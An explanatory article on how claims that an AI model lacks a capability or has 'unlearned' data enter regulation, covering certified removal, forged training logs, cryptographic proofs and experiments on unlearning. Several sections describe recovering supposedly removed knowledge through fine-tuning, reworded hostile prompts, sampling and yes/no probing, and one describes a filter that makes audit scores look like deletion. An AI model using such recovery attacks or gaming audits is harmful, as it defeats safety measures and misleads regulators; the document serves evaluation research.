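# Claims that an AI model lacks a capability: how they enter regulation and procurement, and what evidence is accepted for them

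## What it means to say that a model does not know something

An absence claim states that something is not there, such as disease in a herd or a person's data in a file. Developers of large language models make absence claims about what their models know. A developer may tell a regulator, an export-licensing office or a government buyer that its model cannot help anyone make a certain weapon, or that the model has "unlearned" somebody's records. The officials who read the claim usually did not run the tests behind it. They have to set an evidentiary standard, meaning how much proof they require, of what kind and from whom.

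In its shortest form the claim is one sentence, "the model does not know X". Let X be the method for growing some dangerous virus. The sentence can then mean four things, depending on what the developer did:

- The developer never taught the model X. It took papers about the virus out of the training data, the text from which the model learns, before training began. This is data filtering.
- The developer removed X later, by changing the trained model so that those papers, or the knowledge drawn from them, no longer affect it. Researchers call this removal, or unlearning.
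- The developer suppressed X in the answers, for instance by training the model to refuse. The knowledge may still be inside.
- The product blocks requests about X. A classifier, which is a separate program, checks questions or answers and stops some of them, while the model behind it stays as it was.

A user may see the same refusal in every case. The difference appears when someone obtains the model itself, because the classifier does not come with it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) points out that models anyone can download cannot carry such guardrails on their own.

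The word "unlearned" does not tell a reader which meaning applies. In *Position*, a paper on the overuse of the term, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) found it applied to refusal training, the rewriting of single facts, methods that scramble a model's internal signals, and even filters that leave the model unchanged. They would reserve the word for making a model behave as if it had never seen a specified set of data. Their advice to check what the developer compared the model with is sound even if the field does not adopt their definition. If the comparison is with a reference model retrained from scratch without the data, the claim is about deletion. If the only evidence is that the model stopped answering, the claim is about suppression.

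### Why there is no file to delete

A trained model is a long list of numbers, called weights. During training, a program shows the model passages of text, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Each passage changes many weights that other passages also change, so no part of the list corresponds to a single document, such as a paper about a virus.

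The training data, by contrast, is an ordinary collection of files, and a developer can delete a paper from it. But deleting the paper does not change a model that has already learned from it. To be sure of removing the paper's influence, the developer generally has to train a new model on the remaining data, which Cooper and colleagues describe as often prohibitively expensive at today's scale. Cheaper methods adjust the existing model's weights and aim for a similar result.

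Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small amount of data. A developer can use it to teach a model to refuse questions on a subject. If the model has open weights, meaning weights that anyone can download and alter, an outsider can also use fine-tuning to try to get the model's knowledge of that subject back. In a recovery test, a tester does this to see how much effort it takes.

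The word "know" is also hard to define. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives a measurable definition, in which a model knows a fact to the degree that it ranks correct answers above plausible wrong ones. The researchers ranked answers in two ways, once by the probabilities the model gives to its own words and once with a probe, a small program trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's intermediate computations. In all three small open-weight models, the probe's rankings showed more knowledge than the outputs did on roughly 1,700 questions on topics such as spouses and record labels. The gap averaged 40% and ranged from 14% in one model to 57% in another. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

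The researchers had to supply the right answer before the probe could pick it out, so this is closer to recognition than to recall, and a user with no list of candidates would gain little from it. Still, showing that a model never outputs a fact does not establish that the fact is absent from its weights. A developer who has only that evidence should claim only that the model never outputs the fact.

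### Where removal and policy part ways

Officials who ask for removal usually want to ensure that nobody gets help growing the virus, which is a different goal. Cooper and colleagues, who are computer scientists and lawyers, describe five mismatches between what removal methods do and what policymakers want from them.

If a law requires a developer to remove somebody's data from the training set, filtering the model's answers is not enough, because the data is still there. Removing the data also doesn't guarantee that the information stays out of the model's answers, because the model may be able to infer it from other data. Given "Carlos is going to Susan's house on Thursday" and "Susan lives in Philadelphia", a model can infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, even if no document says so. Cooper and colleagues give more serious examples. A model trained on data about many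 similar people may guess the health status of a person whose own records the developer removed. A school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and hardly anyone would accept a model without school chemistry.

CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, so it had no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse to learn from. It can still draw something very like him because the licensed pictures included people's own photographs, for example from Disney World.

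Cooper and colleagues also give a weaker example, that a model might produce a deleted phone number because it has learned what phone numbers look like. A random-number generator might do the same, and the user would have no way of telling that the number was right. Inference is a serious problem where general principles lead to the answer, as in chemistry, but much less so for arbitrary details that can't be derived from anything else.

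The remaining mismatches concern how people use the model and what else removal changes. Removing information from a model doesn't keep it out of the outputs, since a user can paste the missing material into the question and the model can then reason about it as if it had never been removed. Controlling the outputs doesn't control their use either, since someone who already has a recipe from another source may need only an innocent-looking explanation of one step. Removing one body of facts can also change answers on subjects that seem unrelated. Cooper and colleagues conclude that policymakers should give up the hope of a model that does "everything but X". Their argument, which rests on principle and illustrations, rules out a guarantee, but experiments are needed to measure how much a given method reduces the risk.

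Yoon and colleagues raise the opposite difficulty, that a skill can outlast the examples that taught it. If a developer trained a model on another company's worked mathematics solutions without permission and must now remove them, a test might show that the model no longer reproduces those solutions even though it keeps the general ability it gained from them. A developer may also fully delete a paper and find that the model still answers questions about its contents, because the same facts appeared in other documents the developer was entitled to keep. In that case the developer can truthfully say it deleted the data, but not that the model does not know the facts.

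### The parts of a complete claim

For anyone to be able to check an absence claim, it has to specify five things.

A claim that a model does not know something needs to specify what is absent, where it is absent from, what level counts as absence, who might try to elicit it and with how much effort, and how long the claim holds. "Bomb-making" could cover only step-by-step instructions, or much of the chemistry behind them. The knowledge could be absent from the weights, the model's answers, or the product with its filters switched on. Zero is seldom the right threshold, since guessing earns about 25% on a test with four options per question. A capability is what a model can do when someone competent tries to get it to do it, and a curious teenager, a patient expert and a team that fine-tunes the weights may each find a different capability in the same model. A test result applies to the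 model as it was on the day of the test, and an update or a recovery method that needs fewer resources can make the result obsolete.

Developers often don't publish the counts behind their test results. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) made a preliminary review of nine public documents on leading models and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful answers and trials. Kaur also points out that a harm rate depends on how the testers asked, how they scored the answers and which questions they drew, as well as on the model, so a percentage without those details means very little.

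The claim loses more detail as it is repeated from one document to the next. The example below is invented, including the company, the virus and the numbers. A developer called Corvane publishes a research paper, then a model card (a public summary of a model and its tests), then a safety case (a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use), and then signs a contract with a public-health agency.

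| Document | Wording | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | "After removal training, Corvane-7 answered 27% of 600 four-option questions on growing virus V correctly; guessing gives 25%. Six hours of fine-tuning on public papers raised the score to 61%. We tested in English, in March." | Nothing yet |
| Model card | "Corvane-7 scores near chance on questions about growing virus V." | The fine-tuning result, the language, the date |
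| Safety case | "We have removed knowledge of virus V from Corvane-7, so it cannot help a user to grow it." | The score; a test of answers has become a claim about the weights |
| Contract | "The Supplier warrants that the Model has no knowledge of dangerous pathogens." | The named virus; the promise now covers every pathogen, any user and any effort, with no end date |

Each writer shortened the text for a reader with less time, and none of them lied. The line in the safety case is an inability argument, a claim that the model could not cause the harm even if it or its user tried. Six hours of fine-tuning had already refuted that claim, and the agency plans to fine-tune the model on its own library of virology papers.

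### Reading a clean test

Much of the evidence for absence claims has the form "we asked n times and it never happened". The standard way to read such a result is to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. If the model fails at a true rate p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is about 3/n when p is small. If 300 tests show no failures, the bound is therefore about 1%. At any higher rate, fewer than one in twenty sets of 300 tests would show no failures.

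Doctors have used this rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, for samples above 30, to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. Regulators also use it. The European Commission's 2009 guideline on product information for medicines gives the example of a side effect that nobody saw in 3,600 subjects. The upper limit on its rate is 1 in 1,200, so the manufacturer must list it as "rare". The same guideline tells manufacturers not to claim that specific adverse reactions are absent. A record with no events supports only an upper limit on the rate, which is a worst case rather than an estimate, and the true rate may be far lower.

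Ruling out rare failures takes many test questions. Kaur calculates that a model which gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 questions has a 59% chance of giving none in a 520-question test. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 at the usual 95% confidence level takes nearly 300,000 questions. These figures assume that the questions are independent, but testers often write a few templates and reword them. With 25 versions of each template and a modest correlation between the answers, 300 questions provide about as much information as 88 independent ones, and the lowest failure rate they can rule out rises from 1% to above 3%.

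The bound also holds only for the kind of question sampled, however large the test. Three hundred clean answers to English quiz questions give no bound for questions in Korean, or for requests disguised as fiction, unless there is reason to think the model responds to them in the same way. Someone trying to extract a virus protocol will look for a question that works rather than draw questions at random.

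*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reading medical evidence, asks reviewers to check any "zero events" result for how many patients the researchers followed, for how long, and how thoroughly they searched. The search matters even more with models. Kaur gives the hypothetical example of an expert campaign that would succeed against nine in ten dangerous models and only one in ten acceptable ones. A single clean result from that campaign is as informative as about 4,400 fixed questions aimed at a one-in-1,000 failure. But the whole campaign counts as one trial, however many questions the expert asked, because each question depended on the previous answer.

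All of this depends on knowing how often the campaign would succeed if the model had the knowledge. To find out, testers need a positive control, in which they run the same campaign against a model that certainly has the knowledge. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models, but almost no developers publish the success rate.

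## What can be proved about deletion from a model

The strictest standard for deletion requires that no test can distinguish a model altered by the deletion method from one retrained without the deleted data. The two models' weights need not be identical. Even two retrained models differ, because training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order.

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, stated this as a formula, called (ε, δ)-certified removal. Let U be the model after deletion and R the retrained one. For every set T of possible models,

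P(U ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(R ∈ T) + δ

P(R ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(U ∈ T) + δ

P is the probability, over the random choices in training and deletion, that the model falls in T. T can be any group of models an inspector might care about, such as those that score above 60% on a virology quiz. The number e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. δ (delta) is a small added allowance, roughly the chance that the ratio limit fails. Guo and colleagues set δ to one in 10,000. The inequalities have to hold for every T, every training set and every record someone might ask to delete, so they cover tests nobody has thought of yet.

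Leaving δ aside, a test result can be at most e^ε times as likely from one model as from the other. This factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and about 148 at ε = 5. If an inspector starts out thinking that deletion and retraining are equally likely, a test result could make them at most 52.5% confident that the model came from the deletion method at ε = 0.1, and at most 99.3% confident at ε = 5. A developer could call the model "certified" at either value, so the word means little unless the developer also states ε.

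Researchers still use the criterion. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) applies it to the whole series of models that a developer releases. This matters for open-weight models, because people who downloaded the old version can compare it with the new one. Whether a certificate would satisfy the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is a separate legal question.

### What a certificate costs

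Guo and colleagues proved the guarantee for linear models, which multiply each feature of an input by a weight and add up the results. Their method estimates how much the record changed the weights during training and reverses that change in a single step. This leaves a small error, which can still reveal that the record was used. For example, if a model gives a feature a non-zero weight only when a particular record is in the training data, even a tiny remaining weight reveals that record. The method therefore adds enough random noise during training to hide the error. Each deletion adds to the error, and when the total reaches a fixed limit, the developer has to retrain.

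Supporting deletion reduced accuracy moderately: on a million pictures of scenes, a classifier built to support more than 10,000 deletions got 83.3% right, compared with 88.6% for an ordinary one. Each deletion took half a second, while retraining took two minutes. But the certificate covered only the last, linear layer. The large network beneath it, which turned pictures into features, had been trained on a billion Instagram images, which the researchers treated as public data that nobody would ask to delete.

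Language models are not linear, and *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* notes that nearly all deletion methods with proofs were developed for classifiers and similar models and do not carry over directly to generative AI. Most of the proofs need a convex training problem, which roughly means that training always arrives at the same solution. Work on ordinary neural networks is still limited to small image classifiers. For example, *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports tests on handwritten digits, house numbers and tiny photographs.

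*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) identifies a limit on methods whose certificates hold whatever weights they start from, including random ones. If such a method could always produce a good model in fewer steps than retraining, it could do so from random weights and would itself be a faster way to retrain, which is impossible if retraining already takes the minimum number of steps. The paper concludes that these certificates demand more than deletion requires, so weaker ones could be enough.

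A certificate also holds only under its assumptions. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) test for evidence against a claimed ε. They train a model on a random half of some candidate batches of data, have the method delete that half, and try to guess from the finished model which half it was. The more often they guess right, the larger ε must be. One method has a proof for convex problems only. On an ordinary image network, where that proof does not apply, its ε was 142.5 or more, worse than any method in the study that claimed no proof.

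Two methods whose proofs did apply passed the audit, but a pass is weak evidence. One of them scored about zero even with a target ε of 100,000, which is too high for the guarantee to mean anything. The audit can therefore show that a certificate is false, but not that it is true. It also takes 60 or more rounds of training and deletion, which no developer is likely to pay for with a large language model.

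### From one record to a whole subject

The formula's guarantee covers one record at a time. When a method deletes several records in turn, the factors multiply, so the values of ε add up. Suppose Corvane, the invented developer with the virus model, can delete any single paper at ε = 0.1. The factor is 2.7 for ten papers (ε = 1), 148 for fifty (ε = 5), and a 44-digit number for a thousand (ε = 100), at which point the inequality allows almost any difference between the models. This is a worst case, and the real difference may be far smaller, but the developer has no proof that it is.

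Deleting the papers in one batch doesn't help with the method of Guo and colleagues, because its worst-case error grows with the square of the batch size. When records are deleted one by one, the error grows only in proportion to their number. A developer can instead seek a guarantee for a whole set at once, which is how Sarmasarkar and colleagues define certified unlearning. The developer then has to hide the combined influence of all the papers, which takes more noise or more retraining.

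The definition also requires a list of the exact records to delete, and no such list exists for a subject. Knowledge of how to grow a virus is spread over papers, theses, textbooks and forum posts, many of which mention it only in passing. Corvane can't certify the deletion of documents it hasn't identified.

### Why the weights cannot settle it

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a regulator can't verify a developer's claim of deletion by inspecting the model's weights. Training programs go through the data in small batches, calculate an adjustment to the weights for each example, and apply the average for the batch. Different batches can have nearly the same average, just as different groups of people can have the same average height. A model trained with a certain record can therefore end up with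 the same weights as one trained without it.

A developer can hide the use of an unwanted record even in a training log, which looks like better evidence. The log lists the batches and includes weights saved during training, so a verifier can redo any step and compare the result with the saved weights, allowing for small rounding differences between machines. But the developer holds the log and can replace each batch containing the record with a substitute that leads to almost the same next weights. The edited log then shows training without the record, although the model is unchanged.

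Thudi and colleagues tried this on individual training steps of a small network that reads handwritten digits. With random batches of 1,000 images, they came within about 0.000001 of the original weights. They also proved that, under their assumptions, the chance of finding a good substitute approaches certainty as batches grow. They conclude that the only auditable claim a developer can make is that it ran a particular algorithm under outside scrutiny. Certified removal also depends on such scrutiny, because somebody has to check that the developer ran the certified method.

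Researchers disagree about how easy the forgery is in practice. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the rounding differences and found that existing forgeries often leave errors several orders of magnitude larger. A verifier who sets the tolerance no higher than the real rounding noise would catch them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that, for ordinary data, a random search will almost never find a suitable substitute, so a forger would have to engineer one. These replies make logs more credible than Thudi and colleagues suggested, but they don't show that inspecting the weights alone can prove deletion. They also assume that the verifier has the full log, including the training data, and can rerun the steps.

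### Records that a stranger can check

Developers are reluctant to hand over their data and weights, so cryptographers have turned to zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer show a verifier that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the private inputs. The developer first publishes a commitment, which fixes the data or weights without revealing them, so that it can't alter them afterwards undetected. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) set out a protocol with a proof of training, a proof of unlearning, and a proof that the deleted record is no longer in the committed data.

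*zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets a developer prove it retrained a model without the named records. To prevent forgery, the developer must draw its training batches by a verifiable random procedure rather than choose them. Near-copies of a deleted record remain a problem because they push the weights in the same direction. The system can flag them as suspicious, but random draws don't remove their influence.

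Proofs of this kind are still too slow for language models. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of an image network. They instead prove the score of a fixed set of weights on texts that the auditor picks after the developer has committed to those weights, which is quicker to prove. The operations they benchmarked took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. This would catch a developer who reports one model's score as another's, or who tunes a model to the test. It would not show which data the model learned from.

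*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, November 2026) proposes a method that needs no cryptography. The provider measures how much less likely each text has become under the new model than under the old one. If this figure separates the deleted data from the rest, the provider can show it to the user as evidence. None of eleven existing methods met all four of the paper's criteria: separating the deleted data in this way, forgetting it, keeping other abilities, and not revealing to outsiders what was deleted.

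The remedy trains the model, where necessary, to widen the gap that the audit measures. When a user asks a question, the original model drafts the answer, and a filter rejects drafts that the audit statistic flags. The audit score is as good as a retrained model's, even though the model that learned from the data is still in service. A regulator should treat such a score as evidence of suppression.

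### The dispute over the word

Yoon and colleagues reserve "unlearning" for deletion judged against retraining, so they would not count a filter of this kind. Others use the word for making a model forget a subject or drop a habit. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) extends it to removing toxic answers, biased reasoning and backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model. *KUDA* (2026) mixes the two usages, defining unlearning as the removal of "target knowledge" but treating a model retrained without certain data as the ideal. Another option is to use a second word, as in the title *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026).

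Yoon and colleagues acknowledge good reasons for using "unlearning" broadly. For many purposes, it is enough that the model doesn't answer. Few developers can afford to retrain a leading model for comparison. A retrained model may also be undesirable, since it may give a false answer where the original gave a correct one. They reply that the standard is still distinct even if it is expensive to meet, and that a developer who can't retrain should name a substitute, such as a smaller retrained model or a version saved before the data was added. They would accept "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning" as labels if each came with its own guarantee and comparison.

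The two usages lead to different inspections. Under the narrow one, a regulator can ask for the list of deleted documents, the record of the procedure and the reference model, and then compare the reference model's answers with those of the "unlearned" model. The unlearned model's score should match the reference model's, which may be well above zero. If the reference model answers 40% of the questions about the deleted papers and the unlearned model answers none, the developer has probably trained it to withhold answers.

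Under the broad usage there is often neither a list nor a reference. The regulator first has to decide where the subject ends. For example, Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. The regulator can then check what the model answers and how much effort it takes to bring the knowledge back. These checks are closer to what a safety regulator wants to know, but they can't prove that the knowledge is gone.

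### Deleted data and missing capabilities

Suppose Corvane retrains a model from scratch without 40 papers on virus V and proves cryptographically that it did so. This is the strongest deletion result available (ε = 0), but it covers only the influence of those 40 papers. The new model may still be able to explain how to grow the virus, because it may have learned or inferred this from the remaining data.

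If the reference model has a capability, a certificate of deletion is evidence that the altered model has it too, because the formula requires the altered model to behave like the reference model in every respect. For example, if reference models fail to answer a set of virology questions only 5% of the time, then at ε = 0.1, leaving δ aside, altered models can fail at most about 5.5% of the time. A developer who wants to argue that a model lacks a capability because data was deleted has to show by experiment that the reference model lacks it.

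## Experiments on removing knowledge and on never teaching it

In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich made one of the first claims to have removed knowledge from a large language model, which they had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter series. A year later, a large team of researchers published WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is close to dangerous work but harmless in itself. One biology question asks which viruses can carry genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells.

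The same team proposed a removal method called RMU, for representation misdirection for unlearning. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which turns the words into lists of numbers for the next. RMU fine-tunes the model until text on the unwanted subject produces numbers that point in a random direction, while other text produces nearly the same numbers as before. The later layers then receive little information they can use, and the model does badly on the questions. WMDP is a realistic target because, as *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) notes, the test model had learned the material in its general training, without being taught it specially.

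Recovery tests soon followed. In 2024, Łucki and colleagues restored the benchmark scores of RMU-treated models, as Proud and Fram (2026) recount in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*. Łucki's team either fine-tuned the models on unrelated data or removed a single direction from their internal signals. Unrelated data can't teach a model virology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Deeb and Roger (2024) used similar reasoning in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. They gave an attacker some of the supposedly removed facts to see whether training on those would bring back the others.

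Other testers didn't change the models' weights. Chatbots normally choose each word by a weighted random draw, but removal benchmarks often take the most likely word every time. *Leak@k* reports that information that seemed forgotten under the benchmark setting reliably came back when the researchers used the normal random draw. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) compares models' answers after removal with what a small trained decoder could read from their internal signals. In tests on invented biographies, almost every removal method leaked more information in the signals than in the answers. This matters most for open-weight models, because a customer who sees only the answers can't run such a decoder.

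Removal also damaged knowledge it was meant to leave intact. In *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and Fleming (2025) looked for questions that the original model could answer and the treated one could not. In the worst case, the treated model gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to 98.7% of their test questions. Standard benchmarks had missed these gaps because their questions are fixed.

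### High forgetting scores and high leakage

TOFU is a benchmark of 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors don't exist, researchers know exactly which text a model learned about them from. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft used TOFU in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) to compare six methods of removing knowledge from one small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Hughes posted Microsoft Research's account of the study, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), on 30 November.

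The researchers first taught the model about all 200 authors, then used each method to remove what it had learned about 2, 10 or 20 of them. Four of the six methods change the model's weights. NPO and SimNPO train the model away from the correct answers, AltPO also trains it towards plausible alternatives, and RMU works as described above. The other two, ICUL and SPUL, leave the weights unchanged and add material to each question to steer the model away from the subject.

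The researchers first scored the methods on "forget quality", which compares the treated model with a reference model that never saw the removed authors. TOFU defines this score as the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the two models. A score near 1 means the test found no sign of a difference, but with only 40 questions about two authors, it could easily miss a real difference.

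They then attacked the four methods that change the weights. A second language model wrote hostile versions of the 40 questions in eight styles, such as claiming authority or posing a hypothetical, and rewrote the ones that failed. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors removed | Forget quality, 20 authors removed | Attacks that leaked, 2 authors removed |
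|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.006 | Not attacked |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.001 | Not attacked |
| No removal | – | – | 87.5% |

Removing knowledge lowered leakage by only 3 to 15 percentage points. SimNPO had an almost perfect forget-quality score but still leaked in three out of four attacks.

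The study doesn't report how often the same attacks succeed against a model never trained on the authors, so we can't tell how much of the 75% is real leakage. Some answers are easy to guess. In the paper's main example, an attack gets the treated model to say that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone could guess from his name. The attacker also gets several tries at each question, and the judge makes mistakes. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand and agreed with the judge on seven. In one of the other three, the judge scored a reply as a leak even though the model had invented an architect father and a journalist mother for an author whose parents were a florist and a game developer.

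However, one NPO-treated model repeated word for word a sentence of more than twenty words about another author's parents, which guessing can't explain. The study therefore shows that these methods left some of the text recoverable, but it doesn't reliably estimate how much. Running the same attacks on the never-taught reference model would provide a reliable estimate.

The results also depended heavily on how the attacker asked. Claims of authority worked 82.5% to 90% of the time, and multiple-choice questions 45% to 70%. RMU leaked in 70% of the multiple-choice attacks but in 95% of those that asked the model to complete a passage. When the same attack was tried on the same question, the leakage scores of different methods' models were only weakly correlated (0.29 at most), so testers need to try a range of attacks on each method.

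Plain translations into seven languages produced leaks in only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%). German had the highest rate, at 10%. The team measured these leaks by word overlap, using a threshold it hadn't checked against human judgement, so these figures aren't comparable with the others.

Developers can also make a method look better by choosing the measure. As the number of authors to be forgotten rose from 2 to 20, SPUL's forgetting score on its inventors' measure fell only from 64.1% to 59.5%, while its forget quality fell from 0.266 to about 0.001.

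### A two-part test for removal

Proud and Fram, who work at the AI company Reflection, consider a developer who finds a dangerous capability in a finished model and wants to remove it before releasing the weights. They set two conditions for success:

ΔU(θ; θ₀) ≤ ε

max M_f(cast(a(θ))) ≤ τ, over all attacks a in A(B) and all formats f in F

θ₀ (theta-zero) is the original set of weights and θ the edited one. ΔU is the loss in abilities that the developer wants to keep, and ε is the largest loss it will accept. In the second line, a is an attack on the edited model, and A(B) contains every attack that someone with budget B can afford. "Cast" rounds the weights to the precision in which people will use them. M_f is the model's score on the unwanted capability when the tester asks in format f, such as an open question or a yes/no question, and τ (tau) is the highest acceptable score.

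Because of the "max", only the most successful combination of attack and format counts, not the average. One successful attack therefore proves that the edit failed, while a pass is always provisional because no tester can try every attack in A(B).

Proud and Fram used geography, film directors and the programming language Perl as harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge. They ran their experiments on public models with 67 million to 8 billion weights. None of the methods they tried met both conditions, and they describe four ways the methods failed.

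The first concerns the format of the question. The researchers trained two copies of an 8-billion-weight model to refuse certain geography questions, and to name a plausible wrong place if an attacker stripped out the refusals. Both copies refused all 159 test questions, such as "What is the capital of Canada?" By the 3/n rule, the true rate of answering such direct questions is below about 1.9%, at 95% confidence.

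The researchers then had a much smaller model suggest answers, such as Toronto, Vancouver and Ottawa, and asked the defended model whether each one was the capital, yes or no. They took the candidate for which it leaned most towards "yes". When the right answer was among the candidates, this method found it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the untouched model. The 1.9% bound was correct but covered only direct questions.

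The researchers' control limits what this result shows. Across all 159 facts, including those where the right answer wasn't on the list, the defended model picked correctly 83.7% of the time. The small model's majority answer, with no help from the defended model, was right 85.2% of the time, so an attacker would have gained nothing by consulting the defended model. The experiment refutes the claim that the knowledge is gone, but not the claim that the model gives an attacker no extra help. The researchers also note that they had looked at some of the 159 facts while planning the experiment.

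RMU showed the same split. After the deepest edits, the model ranked the correct completion of a sentence first only 47% to 60% of the time, but the right answer could still be identified through yes/no questions for every fact tested. All 24 versions of RMU in this experiment also damaged other abilities beyond the limit the researchers had set.

A defence against one kind of attack didn't carry over to another. Three models trained to withstand a known way of cutting refusals out of the weights kept 89% to nearly 100% of their refusals under that attack, while ordinary refusal training kept none. But after eight steps of fine-tuning, the smallest amount tested, both kinds of model had largely stopped refusing. (A step is one adjustment of the weights.)

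The second failure concerns when to stop editing the model. The researchers tried to remove a model's ability to write working code in the programming language Perl while keeping its ability to write Python and Bash. When they edited all 36 layers in one closely watched run, the share of Perl problems solved declined slowly and then fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six steps. Most runs that edited several layers damaged other abilities or made the model produce cut-off replies before reaching a clean stopping point.

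Editing a single layer had fewer side effects. All five such runs halved the model's Perl performance and passed every check for side effects. But training on just eight examples then restored at least half of the lost performance in each run. A developer who reported only the first result would have made a true and impressive claim while leaving out this recovery.

The third failure comes from rounding. The training program stored weights as 32-bit numbers, but developers usually release 16-bit copies. Converting to the 16-bit format rounds away any change smaller than roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight. In two early Perl runs, the versions in training had lost 2.3 to 7.2 times as much of their ability to predict correct programs as the saved copies had. A developer who tested the training version would have overstated how much ability had been removed from the saved copy.

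Rounding can also make a model seem more resistant to recovery attacks than it is. It wiped out about 82% of what the gentlest attack had regained, but almost all of the gains from somewhat stronger attacks survived, so rounding is no defence. Tests for an absence claim should therefore use the exact file that customers will receive, run in the way that they will run it.

The fourth failure was in finding which weights to edit. If researchers could locate the weights that hold a fact, they might delete it without harming related facts. Proud and Fram tried four methods that aim to do this, and none clearly beat untargeted editing. One method's edits resisted recovery better than RMU's did, but some edits to randomly chosen parts of the model resisted it as well. Without that control, the researchers might have credited the method with finding the right weights. Another method reduced the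 targeted film knowledge from 90% to 66–70% before it began to harm the model's knowledge of other films.

Proud and Fram conclude that removing knowledge after training can't yet support a safety case by itself for an open-weight model. Their evidence is strong for the methods and models they tested. But they didn't test real weapons knowledge or models as large as the leading ones, and several results come from exploratory runs or from problems they had also used to choose the edits.

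### Comparing recovery with learning

If a model does well on medical questions after its medical knowledge was removed and it was then fine-tuned on medical papers, the knowledge may have remained hidden in its weights, or the model may have learned it from the papers. To tell which, a tester has to give the same training to a model that never had the knowledge and compare how long the two models take to do well.

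Shilov, Cloud and colleagues compared removing knowledge from a model with never teaching it in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). They trained small models (254 million weights) on English Wikipedia, some with the biology articles and some without. They used RMU to remove biology from a model that had learned it, then fine-tuned every model on biology until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model.

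The RMU model took 50 steps. The model that had never been trained on the biology articles took 325, and one that had also not been trained on medicine, chemistry and earth science took 350. If RMU had removed the biology knowledge, its model should have needed about as many steps as the others. It needed less than a sixth as many, so most of the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, tested the opposite case, a model that had never learned certain facts. They applied four removal methods to it as a precaution and then fine-tuned it on the facts. Fine-tuning raised the RMU version's score from 0.032 to 0.257 and the NPO version's from 0.112 to 0.326, on a scale that measures how easily an answer can be drawn out. The methods lowered the final scores somewhat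 but didn't prevent the model from learning the facts. A low score at release is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a model will learn the subject afterwards. Li and colleagues propose a method that also weakens the paths through which the model learns, and report that it resists such fine-tuning better than the earlier methods.

### Leaving the material out

Data filtering avoids hidden knowledge by keeping the material out of the training data. In the largest open experiment described here, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without material related to biological weapons. The team came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute.

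The full version of the filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen", and kept the roughly 91% of documents with fewer than two of them. A classifier then selected which of the remaining documents to remove. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, about 8.4% of the main training data.

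O'Brien and colleagues had to fix WMDP before using it to measure the result, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing gives 25%. They left out the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On this harder version, the filtered models scored at chance. They found no loss on general tests of knowledge and common sense.

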